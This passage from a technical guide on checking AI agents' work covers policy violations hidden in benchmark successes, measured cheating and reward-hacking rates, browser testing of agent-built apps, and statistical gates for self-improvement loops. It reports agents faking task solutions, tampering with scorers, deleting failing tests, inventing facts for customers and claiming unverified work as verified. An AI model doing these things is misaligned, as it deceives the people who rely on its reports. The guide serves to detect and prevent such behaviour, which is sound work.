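Cao and colleagues looked for such violations in runs that tau-bench had graded as successes. They tested three models on airline and retail tasks, four times per task. GPT-5, acting as judge, read each transcript and the company's policy. A success counted as clean only if the agent met six conditions: it followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

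| Model and tasks | Successes by tau-bench's grading | Clean successes | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% of runs | 58% of runs | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The last column covers more than the successes that relied on forbidden actions. In the airline tasks, actions against policy made up 35 percent of GPT-5's violations, 30 percent of Kimi's and 24 percent of Mistral's. Most of the rest were false statements to the customer. Mistral, for example, made up flight details and miscalculated refunds. Telling a customer the wrong rule but giving the right refund is less serious than skipping a required approval, but both count equally under the six conditions.

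Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged for violations, and confirmed the violation in 94 to 95 percent of them. They didn't measure how many violations the judge missed, so the true shares could be higher. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, which may have worked in its favour.

For an agent in use, the most serious rules are worth checking automatically in the log. If the policy requires an identity check before any refund, a short program can confirm that the check came first. The judge model then only has to assess the agent's statements, where the wording matters.

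Cheating on a test can distort scores just as badly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of security exercises in which a correct answer is supposed to show that the agent solved the problem. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average. That fell to 26.1 percent after the researchers audited the record of every run and removed passes with signs of cheating. In the removed runs, agents typically tried to get the answer without solving the task.

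In the runs behind these figures, the instructions didn't mention cheating or forbid looking things up online, so some agents may not have broken any rule they knew of. A pass counted as cheated if the record showed any attempt to cheat, even if the agent might have solved the task anyway.

The 26.1 percent understates what the models could do without cheating. When Kouremetis and colleagues added an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, the share of clean passes rose to 36 percent, while the overall pass rate hardly changed, at 42 percent. (This comparison excludes one model whose runs with the new instruction were invalid.) Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20. After a cheated pass, the agent should therefore get another attempt with the rule stated and the shortcut blocked, because recording a failure may lose a candidate that the agent could have produced properly.

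Instructions reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Models attempted to cheat on 33 percent of tasks with no instruction, and on 8.5 percent with a sterner warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Even with that warning, eight models passed tasks by cheating.

Finding the cheating took a judge model, a program that searched for known signs, and people who settled the remaining disagreements. The judge alone tended to miss signs buried in records of more than 100 messages. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, and a program can detect when an agent uses them. This avoids relying on a judge or a human reader, but it can't detect cheating that doesn't use a planted shortcut.

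### How far cheating rates differ between models

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The rates below for GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's front page, and the others come from Faisal.

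| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true cheating rate could plausibly be almost as high as the estimate for Gemini 4 Neon or about as low as the one for GPT-6.2 Astra. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, so a team should repeat its checks after switching models, even to another model from the same company.

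The checks are still necessary in a long loop, even when the rate of cheating is low. Assuming the rounds are independent and resemble Gray Swan's scenarios, the chance of at least one cheat in 150 rounds is about 70 percent at a rate of 0.8 percent per run, and more than 99 percent at a rate of 4.1 percent.

Cheating also depends on what an agent has seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated. Seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat deterred some agents, but 34 percent still cheated.

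In Park and Choi's design, the agent in the next round must first read a note about the rejected candidate. Vaid's results suggest that this note should state which requirement the candidate failed without describing the cheat. It is also best to keep the rejected code where later agents can't read it.

### Symptoms and what to check next

Public reports of misbehaving agents are little help in estimating how common each problem is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from users' posts, and a language model labelled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and users can only report what they notice.

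Most of the symptoms below could have a harmless or a worrying cause, so each needs a further check before anyone rejects the candidate.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are missing, or more of them are skipped than before | The agent removed failing tests, or the task removed the feature that they covered | Run the incumbent's tests on the candidate, and have a person approve each removal |
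| A test passes, but the stored state shows no matching change | The system refused the write, the requirement was already met, or the test reads only the agent's own status report | Query the system directly, then run the same test on the untouched state |
| The candidate works only in the agent's own environment | It needs an uncommitted file, a package installed by hand or leftover data | Build the candidate and the incumbent from clean copies |
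| Visible tests pass and hidden tests fail | The program contains stored answers, its features don't work together, or a hidden test is wrong | Run the hidden tests on a version known to be good, then read the failing cases |
| The visible score jumps while the program gets much shorter | The agent found a simpler solution, or replaced the program with stored answers | Search the code for test inputs and expected outputs |
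| The required record is correct, but other records changed too | The agent caused a side effect, or somebody else was using the system | List every change made from the agent's account |
| The final state is correct, but the log lacks a required step | The agent broke a rule or took a shortcut, or the log is incomplete | Repeat the task with the rule stated and the shortcut closed |

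## Testing the running application in a browser

A candidate can build cleanly, pass every test and still give visitors a page that doesn't work. Most automated tests call one part of the program directly. On a room-booking site, a unit test might give two overlapping time slots to the function that compares them and check that it finds the clash. The test never opens the page, so it would still pass if the "Book" button did nothing, or if the server saved bookings without calling the function. *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser* (Ogbemudia, 2026) describes agents that run the formatter, type checker and tests, then report "Implemented and verified" although nobody has opened the page.

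Applications that agents build often have faults that appear only in use. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, build 102 web applications from long, detailed instructions. The applications ran, but 79 had at least one confirmed bug. In a shooting game, for example, pausing between waves of enemies left the countdown running and the pause screen stuck in place.

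### How browser automation works

Playwright, an open-source library from Microsoft, lets a program control a real browser. The program opens an address, finds a button or field, clicks or types, and reads what the page shows next. Part of a test for the booking site could look like this:

```
await page.getByLabel('Start time').fill('10:30');
await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Book' }).click();
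await expect(page.getByText('Room already booked')).toBeVisible();
```

The first line enters a start time, the second clicks the button, and the third waits a few seconds for the error message. The test fails if the message doesn't appear.

Playwright waits to click a button until it is visible, enabled and not covered by anything. A test can also skip these checks by running code inside the page to trigger the button directly. Such a test can pass even if no visitor could press the button, so ordinary clicks and typing are better evidence that the application works.

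A person can write these commands in advance, or an agent can write them as it explores the page. The agent often reads the page through its accessibility tree, the list of buttons, fields and text that browsers also provide to screen readers. It may need screenshots too, because the tree may not show overlapping text or a wrong picture.

### The procedure

1. Agree on testable behaviour before the agent writes any code. "Booking works" is too vague. "After a user books Room A from 10:00 to 11:00, the calendar shows the booking" can pass or fail.
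2. Deploy a clean build with known data. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestPilot*, restored the database before every test, so that records left by one test couldn't affect the next.
3. Use the site as a visitor would, starting from a page that visitors can reach.
4. Check what the page shows, then query the database directly.
5. Reload the page and check again. A page can display a booking that exists only in the browser's memory.
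6. Try invalid input, such as an empty field or an impossible date.
7. Repeat the older tests, including those for features that the agent wasn't asked to touch.

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, automated much of this procedure in a system called TDDev. It turns the user's request into draft tests for the user to review, deploys the application, has a tester agent use it in a browser, and sends the coding agent a report on each failure. On 20 applications, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both builder and tester, this loop raised the score on human-written tests from 67.8 percent to between 83.2 and 91.5 percent, depending on how the researchers organised the loop.

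A user would probably see smaller gains than those reported. The coding agent fixed its work using the same human-written tests that decided its final score, so the results don't show how well the applications handled anything those tests left out. Sonnet 4.6 was both the tester and the final grader, so it may have repeated its testing mistakes when grading.

Repairs can also break features that used to work. In one variant of the loop, the agent built the whole application and then repaired it in rounds. With the model MiniMax-M3, the tester's score fell from one round to the next at least once for 14 of the 20 applications. Some of those drops may be errors by the tester, but the logs show that repairs to shared navigation and data code made earlier tests fail. The last version of an application may therefore not be the best, so each version is worth saving.

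### Testing a site that must refuse overlapping bookings

Agents often overlook rules that a request implies but doesn't state. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meeting-room booking site, which must not let two people book the same room at overlapping times.

The rule needs an exact definition. A new booking overlaps an existing one for the same room if it starts before the existing one ends and ends after the existing one starts. Suppose the database holds one booking, for Room A from 10:00 to 11:00. A tester could then try these:

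| New booking | How it relates to the existing one | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Room A, 10:00–11:00 | Same time | Refuse |
| Room A, 10:30–11:30 | Starts during it | Refuse |
| Room A, 9:30–10:30 | Ends during it | Refuse |
| Room A, 10:15–10:45 | Falls inside it | Refuse |
| Room A, 9:30–11:30 | Surrounds it | Refuse |
| Room A, 11:00–12:00 | Starts as it ends | Accept |
| Room B, 10:00–11:00 | Different room | Accept |

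The 9:30–11:30 attempt catches the easy mistake of checking only whether the new booking starts or ends during the old one. A program with that bug would accept this booking, which starts before the old one and ends after it. The last two rows catch a site that refuses every booking, which would pass the first five.

After a refusal, the page should show an error message, the calendar should show one booking, and the database should hold one record. The tester then reloads the page and looks at the calendar again.

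The next test needs two browser sessions, logged in as different users. Both users open the form while the room is free. The first user books it, and then the second submits the form for the same slot without reloading the page. The second user's page still shows the room as free, so the server has to detect the conflict.

A harder version of the test submits both forms at the same moment. A server that checks for a clash before saving a booking can still accept both requests if it checks the second before saving the first. This depends on timing, so a few passes are weak evidence that the server prevents double bookings. A database rule that forbids overlapping records is more dependable.

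Invalid input needs its own checks. A booking from 11:00 to 10:00 doesn't overlap the existing one under the definition above, so a program that tests only for overlaps would accept it. The older tests should include moving and cancelling bookings. Moving the 10:00 booking to 10:15 will fail if the program compares the new time with the booking's old record, and cancelling the booking should make the room available again.

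Kong and colleagues' results suggest that much of the difficulty is in stating the rule. When models wrote their own checklists, they included only 40 to 54 percent of the constraints on a human-written list. The constraint category covers both conflicts like this one and input validation. GPT-5.1 found 28 percent of the violated constraints with its own checklist and 77 percent with the human-written one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 20 to 73 percent.

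### Separate agents for building and testing

An agent tends to be lenient when it judges a page it wrote. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a system that divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A builder writes the program one feature at a time. An evaluator uses the running application through Playwright, checks its server and database, and reports bugs.

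Before each stage, the builder proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. The agreed criteria are detailed, with 27 for the stage that included a game's level editor. The evaluator also grades broader qualities, such as functionality and visual design, and the stage fails if any grade falls below its threshold.

The engineer asked both a single agent and the three-agent system to build a program for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked finished and its characters appeared on the screen, but they didn't respond to input because the code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. The three-agent system's program produced a playable game, although the character could overlap a platform, and a wall blocked the way forward. The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much.

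This comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten stages, so the two systems weren't building to the same specification. The account also compares only one run of each.

The account also reports that in early runs, the evaluator found real problems but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features that it hadn't explored thoroughly.

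After moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the stages and had the evaluator test the application after the builder had finished. The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the stronger model handled reliably, but was still useful for harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

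Whether a separate tester is worth its cost therefore depends on the model and the task. A team can find out by running the tester on a random sample of candidate changes and counting the confirmed bugs that would otherwise have been released.

### How many defects automated testers find

Researchers usually score a tester on precision and recall. Precision is the share of its reports that describe real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that it reports. F1 combines the two:

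F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a site has 10 defects and a tester files 12 reports, three of which are correct. The tester's precision is 25 percent, its recall is 30 percent and its F1 is 27 percent.

Kong and colleagues published WebTestBench in March 2026. They used an AI website builder to make 100 applications, and people checked 1,750 items on them, of which 448 failed. Ten models then wrote their own checklists and tested the applications. GPT-5.1 did best, with an average F1 of 26.4 percent, precision of 25.8 percent and recall of 33.3 percent across the applications. Claude Opus 4.5 had a recall of 16.5 percent.

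With a recall of one third, the tester misses about two of every three defects. Suppose half of all candidates have one defect and the rest have none. Even if the tester never raised a false alarm, a clean report would only increase the chance that a candidate is sound from 50 to 60 percent.

F1 can mislead, though. A tester that marked every item on the human-written checklist as failed, without checking the site, would have a precision of about 26 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of about 41 percent. Given the same checklist, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly better, with F1 scores of 47 and 49 percent.

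The setup may also have limited the models' performance. Kong and colleagues told them to list at most 20 items and not to use screenshots. Some items were about whether pictures suited the site's subject, which is hard to judge without seeing them.

Hong and colleagues' benchmark, CATTest, followed in September 2026. It gave its testers screenshots and had them look for bugs in the 102 applications described above without a checklist. Of 17 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding 43 percent of the known bugs on average, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 42 percent and GPT-5.5 at 39 percent. The average also gives credit for correctly reporting no bugs. All of these models are older than the leading ones in Gray Swan's tracker, so current models may do better.

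CATTest also asked for a verdict on each application, which makes it possible to judge the testers as gates. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Tester | Passed, of 23 applications without known bugs | Passed, of 79 with known bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 5 |

Of the applications that Opus 4.7 passed, 69 percent had no known bugs, compared with 23 percent of all the applications. That makes its approval quite informative, but it also rejected 12 of the 23 applications without known bugs. GPT-5.4 caught just as many faulty applications while finding only 18 percent of the bugs, so it must have rejected many of them for the wrong reasons.

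When a testing agent gives the wrong reason for a failure, the coding agent in the loop acts on it. Liang and colleagues used the model Qwen3.5 as both builder and tester, and the tester often failed to find a button that was there and reported a fault in the application. It marked 56 percent of tests as failures, and the builder abandoned 49 percent of features. Replacing only the tester, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, reduced test failures to 21 percent and abandoned features to 12 percent.

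Testers do much better when they know what should happen. Teoh and colleagues' system, WebTestPilot, receives written steps with their expected results. It found 96 percent of the 100 bugs that the researchers planted in four established open-source applications, and 96 percent of its reports were right. It also caught 22 of 23 real bugs that the researchers reproduced from public bug reports. TDDev's tester also receives written tests. When Liang and colleagues checked it, it was right in all 20 tests of broken programs but wrongly failed 5 of 20 tests of working ones. All the programs were tiny, and the broken ones had obvious faults, such as a calculator that subtracted instead of adding.

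The software around a model also affects how many defects it finds. In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which also uses planted defects, Claude Opus found 42 percent of them in a simple setup and 73 percent when it ran in Claude Code.

| Study | What the tester received | Best tester | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | The instruction for building the site | GPT-5.1 | 33% |
| Kong and colleagues | A human-written checklist | GPT-5.1 | 63% |
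| Hong and colleagues | A description of the site's features | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% |
| *GUITAR-Bench* | No list of expected results | Claude Opus in Claude Code | 73% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Written steps and expected results | WebTestPilot with GPT-4.1 | 96% |

The defects differ from study to study, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Only Kong and colleagues' two rows isolate the effect of better instructions. In those rows, the checklist nearly doubled the share of defects found. The instructions also have to be complete. When Teoh and colleagues removed a tenth of the sentences at random, the share of tests that WebTestPilot could finish fell from 100 to 70 percent.

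Testers sometimes see a defect and explain it away, as Anthropic's evaluator did. In one CATTest application, a countdown timer showed two digits stacked in each space meant for one. Claude Opus 4.7 counted the extra digits, decided it had caught the timer mid-animation, and passed the application. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), in which agents have to find and fix a bug without a bug report, includes a similar case. All four agents the researchers inspected saw the failure, but only two treated it as a bug.

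One remedy is to let a program make the final comparison. When WebTestPilot adds a product to a shopping cart, the model writes a check that the new subtotal equals the old subtotal plus the product's price. The model still has to write the right check and read the prices correctly, but it can't override the result if the total is wrong.

### Scripts, models and people

**Cost.** A fixed script costs almost nothing to rerun. In CATTest, testing an application with Claude Opus 4.7 took 9.1 minutes and cost about $1.77. One such test in each round of a 150-round loop would take about 23 hours and cost about $266. People's time usually costs more. In a small study by Liang and colleagues, three developers using an ordinary AI website builder spent 4.7 minutes of a 15-minute session testing and correcting its work.

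A recording can save reviewers some of that time. *Let your AI agent capture its changes with the Playwright CLI* (2026) describes how the coding agent on Deschryver's team records itself using the changed page and attaches the video to its proposal. But the agent chooses what to record, so the reviewer should check the video against the agreed criteria.

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of a program. Fixed scripts can be flaky when a page loads slowly, and they break when the page changes. Teoh and colleagues found that after changes to several pages, Playwright scripts still located the right element in 29 of 40 cases, compared with 39 for WebTestPilot.

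Tests written by a model can also be flaky. According to *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), an earlier study ran model-written tests five times each, and 76 percent of those that built correctly passed every time. Some of the others failed every time, so fewer than 24 percent were flaky. The study didn't cover browser tests, where more can go wrong. If a model drives the browser and gets each step right 98 percent of the time, it will complete a 20-step test without error only 67 percent of the time.

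Rerunning a failed test helps to identify flakiness, but accepting a change as soon as one run passes is risky. If a real bug appears in half of all attempts, a rule that requires only one pass in three tries will let it through 88 percent of the time. It's better to record every result and run the same test on the version without the agent's changes.

A script checks only what its author thought of, but models can suggest more checks. TDDev's test writer covered 89 percent of 647 human-written tests, though it often missed details that the request didn't mention, such as confirmation messages. Models also found a substantial number of bugs in the CATTest applications that human testers had missed.

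Reading the code is a poor substitute for testing the application in a browser. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the CATTest applications' code without a browser, it found 36 percent of the known bugs, but only 11 percent of its reports matched a known bug, compared with 38 percent when it used a browser. Some of the unmatched reports may describe real bugs missing from the list.

These strengths suggest having people agree on the criteria, including the implied rules, and having a model explore each promising candidate for faults that the criteria missed. Once a person has confirmed a bug, the agent can save the steps that reproduce it as a fixed script, which takes little compute to run on every later candidate.

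## Telling a real score gain from noise

A change can work as intended and still not improve the agent. The usual test is to run the old and new versions on a set of tasks and compare their scores. But an agent's score varies from run to run even when the agent hasn't changed, so a version that solves 64 tasks out of 100 isn't necessarily better than one that solves 61. Most of the research on this problem concerns agents that edit their own prompts and tools, but the same statistics apply to any change that can be scored task by task.

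### Making the comparison fair

Both versions should attempt the same tasks with the same computing resources, because memory alone can shift a score by several points. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Only the resource limits changed between runs. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

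The gap had two causes. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further made the tasks easier, since the agent could, for example, install large libraries that had previously exhausted the memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents repair bugs in open-source projects. Five times the memory added 1.54 points there. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

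Anthropic's engineers also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though they didn't measure this. An old score for the current version is therefore a poor baseline, even on the same machines. It's safer to run the current and new versions side by side. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that does this. It gives both versions the same batch of tasks and matching random seeds, and keeps their working copies separate so that neither can affect the other.

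The incumbent also needs the same number of attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined loops in which an agent rewrites its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Such a loop attempts each task many times while it searches, so the researchers gave the original harness five attempts at each task too. The table gives average scores for three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

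| Method | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original harness, five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Evolved harness, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Evolved harness, any of five attempts | not reported | 79.0% |

Without the tests, the model had to pick the best of its own five attempts. With them, a task counted as solved if any attempt passed, so the right comparison for 82.0 is 79.0, not 69.7. In both cases, five tries with the old harness did better than rewriting it.

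Wang and colleagues then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose among them, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average test score was 63.2 percent both before and after evolution, though 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points.

Some gains remain even against a fair baseline. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, letting the agent rewrite its harness during each game raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 under the same limit on actions. These games leave more room for improvement and give detailed feedback during play. The agent adapted to one game at a time, so the result doesn't show that a harness evolved on one game would help with another.

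A weak starting point can also make a self-improvement loop look more effective than it is. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), the model Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own instructions, starting from a single sentence. Its score at sorting questions by type rose 37 to 39 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the first rewrite. Almost any sensible set of instructions would have beaten the original sentence. When the model started from competent instructions, only 5 percent of its rewrites were better than the version they were meant to replace.

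### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks each word. Each combination attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. The best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst, depending on the combination.

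Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the noise, because small differences in how computers schedule and round their calculations can still change which word a model writes. In one pair of runs, a model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. It searched one file in the first run and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

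An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same agent's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, even though the researchers reset the software to the same state before each run.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each version are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. That number depends on the standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically fall from their average.

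| Real gain | Standard deviation of 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the middle column, which is the typical case in their data, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine runs of each version, or 9,000 task attempts. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36,000 attempts. Few teams could run that many in every round of a loop.

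More runs don't make up for too few tasks. Nine runs on 40 tasks give a precise score for those 40 tasks, but they aren't equivalent to one run on 360 different tasks. If the 40 happen to suit the candidate, every repeat will favour it.

### Why "keep it if the score rose" fails

Most self-improvement loops use what researchers call the greedy rule: promote the candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose that a candidate is worthless, but its different wording changes the outcome on 10 tasks. Each of the 10 is equally likely to be a win (the candidate passes and the incumbent fails) or a loss (the reverse). The candidate scores higher if it wins at least six, and the chance of that is

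(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 38%

The numbers in brackets are how many of the 1,024 equally likely sequences contain six, seven, eight, nine and ten wins. Over 20 such proposals, the greedy rule makes about 7.5 false promotions on average.

If any rise in score is enough for promotion, nearly half of worthless candidates will pass even a bigger test. When a worthless candidate changes 100 outcomes, its wins exceed its losses 46 percent of the time, which is more often than when it changes 10, because ties are rarer. More tasks do make false gains smaller and harmful candidates easier to reject.

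### The winner's curse

The greedy rule also makes gains look larger than they are. A candidate's measured gain is its true gain plus an error, and candidates with positive errors are more likely to pass. So even if the error averages zero across all candidates, it averages above zero among the promoted ones, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

Suppose a candidate makes an agent 3 points worse, and the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of 3 points. The score will still rise 16 percent of the time, and these false gains will average about 1.6 points. Picking the best of several candidates adds to the problem. If four candidates change nothing and their errors are independent, the best of them will look about 3 points better than the incumbent on average.

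The error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If a candidate changes the outcome on a tenth of the tasks, the standard deviation is about 8 points with 16 tasks and 2 points with 256. Hu and Tang tested loops that used 16 or 256 items for selection, then checked the results on 600 other items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher on the selection items than on the other 600. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

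The same thing happened with GEPA, a widely used program for optimising prompts. All rows below used 16 selection items. Banking77 contains questions from bank customers, TREC contains general questions to be sorted by type, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| What was being improved | Task | Gain on the selection items | Gain on 600 other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, basic prompt | TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
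| GEPA, basic prompt | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, basic prompt | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, its own best prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, its own best prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, competent instructions | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, competent instructions | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

When a search reuses the same items, it fits their quirks and the exaggeration grows. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops, this had added 13.6 points to the selection score after 11 to 20 rounds in the 16-item runs, and 1.7 points in the 256-item runs. A lucky score may also make an incumbent harder to beat, which would block later false promotions but also real improvements. Hu and Tang found signs of this effect but couldn't isolate it.

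To correct the exaggerated total, they set aside 64 audit items that the loop never uses to choose anything, then score the original and final versions on them. That takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop uses over 20 rounds. In their runs, the audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains, so measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred items. The agent also must not have access to the audit items.

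### The PACE test, step by step

A better gate asks for more evidence than a higher score. ZayxShawn proposed one in June 2026 called PACE, short for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation. It treats each comparison as a series of bets on the candidate:

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same task.
2. If both pass or both fail, ignore the task. It gives no information about which version is better.
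3. Start with a stake of 1.
4. Multiply the stake by 1.5 for each win and by 0.5 for each loss.
5. Promote the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

Pairing the results by task keeps either version from scoring higher because it got easier tasks. Betting half of the stake on the candidate each time, at even odds, multiplies the stake by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. If the two versions are equally good, the bet is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1.

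Eight straight wins are enough, because they bring the stake to 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. A loss halves the stake, so with one loss it takes ten wins, which bring the stake to 28.8. Nine wins and one loss give 19.2, which just misses.

| Losses so far | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 |

The worthless candidate in the earlier example, which changed 10 outcomes, could pass only by winning the first eight. The chance of that is 1 in 256, compared with a 38 percent chance of passing under the greedy rule. Twenty such proposals would produce 0.08 false promotions on average instead of 7.5.

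#### Why stopping early is allowed

Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test and stopping at the first success is a well-known mistake, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose someone applies a one-sided 5 percent test after every changed outcome and promotes the candidate the first time it passes. By the twentieth changed outcome, a candidate that is no real improvement will have passed about 10 percent of the time.

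PACE avoids this because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable. If the candidate is only as good as the incumbent, the average stake stays at 1 whenever the betting ends. Suppose the betting ends when the stake reaches 20, and call the chance of this P. Those cases contribute at least 20 × P to the average, and the others contribute at least zero because the stake never goes negative. So 20 × P is at most 1, and P is at most 5 percent. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which applies to any such game, however long it lasts. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the bets lose money on average and the chance is even lower.

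A worthless candidate has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold of 20, even if the betting never ends. Within 20 changed outcomes, the chance is only about 2 percent. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers the upper limit from 5 percent to 1 percent.

#### What the test misses

PACE gives evidence about whether a candidate is better, but it doesn't measure by how much. Eight wins and no losses could come from 40 tasks, a gain of 20 points, or from 4,000 tasks, a gain of 0.2 points.

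The fixed bet also makes small improvements hard to detect. When each bet is half the stake, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63 percent of the changed outcomes. A candidate that wins 60 percent is a real improvement, but its stake will usually shrink, so extra tasks are unlikely to help. If each bet were a fifth of the stake (multiplying it by 1.2 or 0.8), the stake would tend to grow for that candidate, though detecting the improvement would typically take about 150 changed outcomes. The bet can be any size, as long as the size doesn't depend on the outcome of the task being bet on.

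### What happened when PACE ran in a loop

ZayxShawn compared gates in loops that edited the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models. The loops used 40 problems to choose candidates and 120 others, hidden from the gates, to judge whether each promotion was false.

In the runs with a harmful instruction planted in the prompt, removing that instruction was the one large improvement available. The greedy rule promoted three or more candidates per run on average, and 30 to 42 percent of those promotions were false. PACE promoted only one candidate per run, the real improvement. It also used about 18 percent fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

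Other runs had no large improvement to find, and the agent's answers varied randomly, as they would in normal use. The greedy rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, of which 72 to 100 percent were false. Over nine runs that comes to about 148 promotions, compared with two under PACE. The published rates imply that both of PACE's promotions were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under the greedy rule and none under PACE.

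These results show that the greedy rule promotes many changes whose score gains are just noise. They are weaker evidence for PACE, because a simpler paired test did as well in the runs with the planted instruction and almost as well in the others. The planted improvement was also very large, at 57 to 74 points. When ZayxShawn used a milder instruction, the greedy rule gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. All the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the agents edited only prompts, so the results may not carry over to large models that rewrite code.

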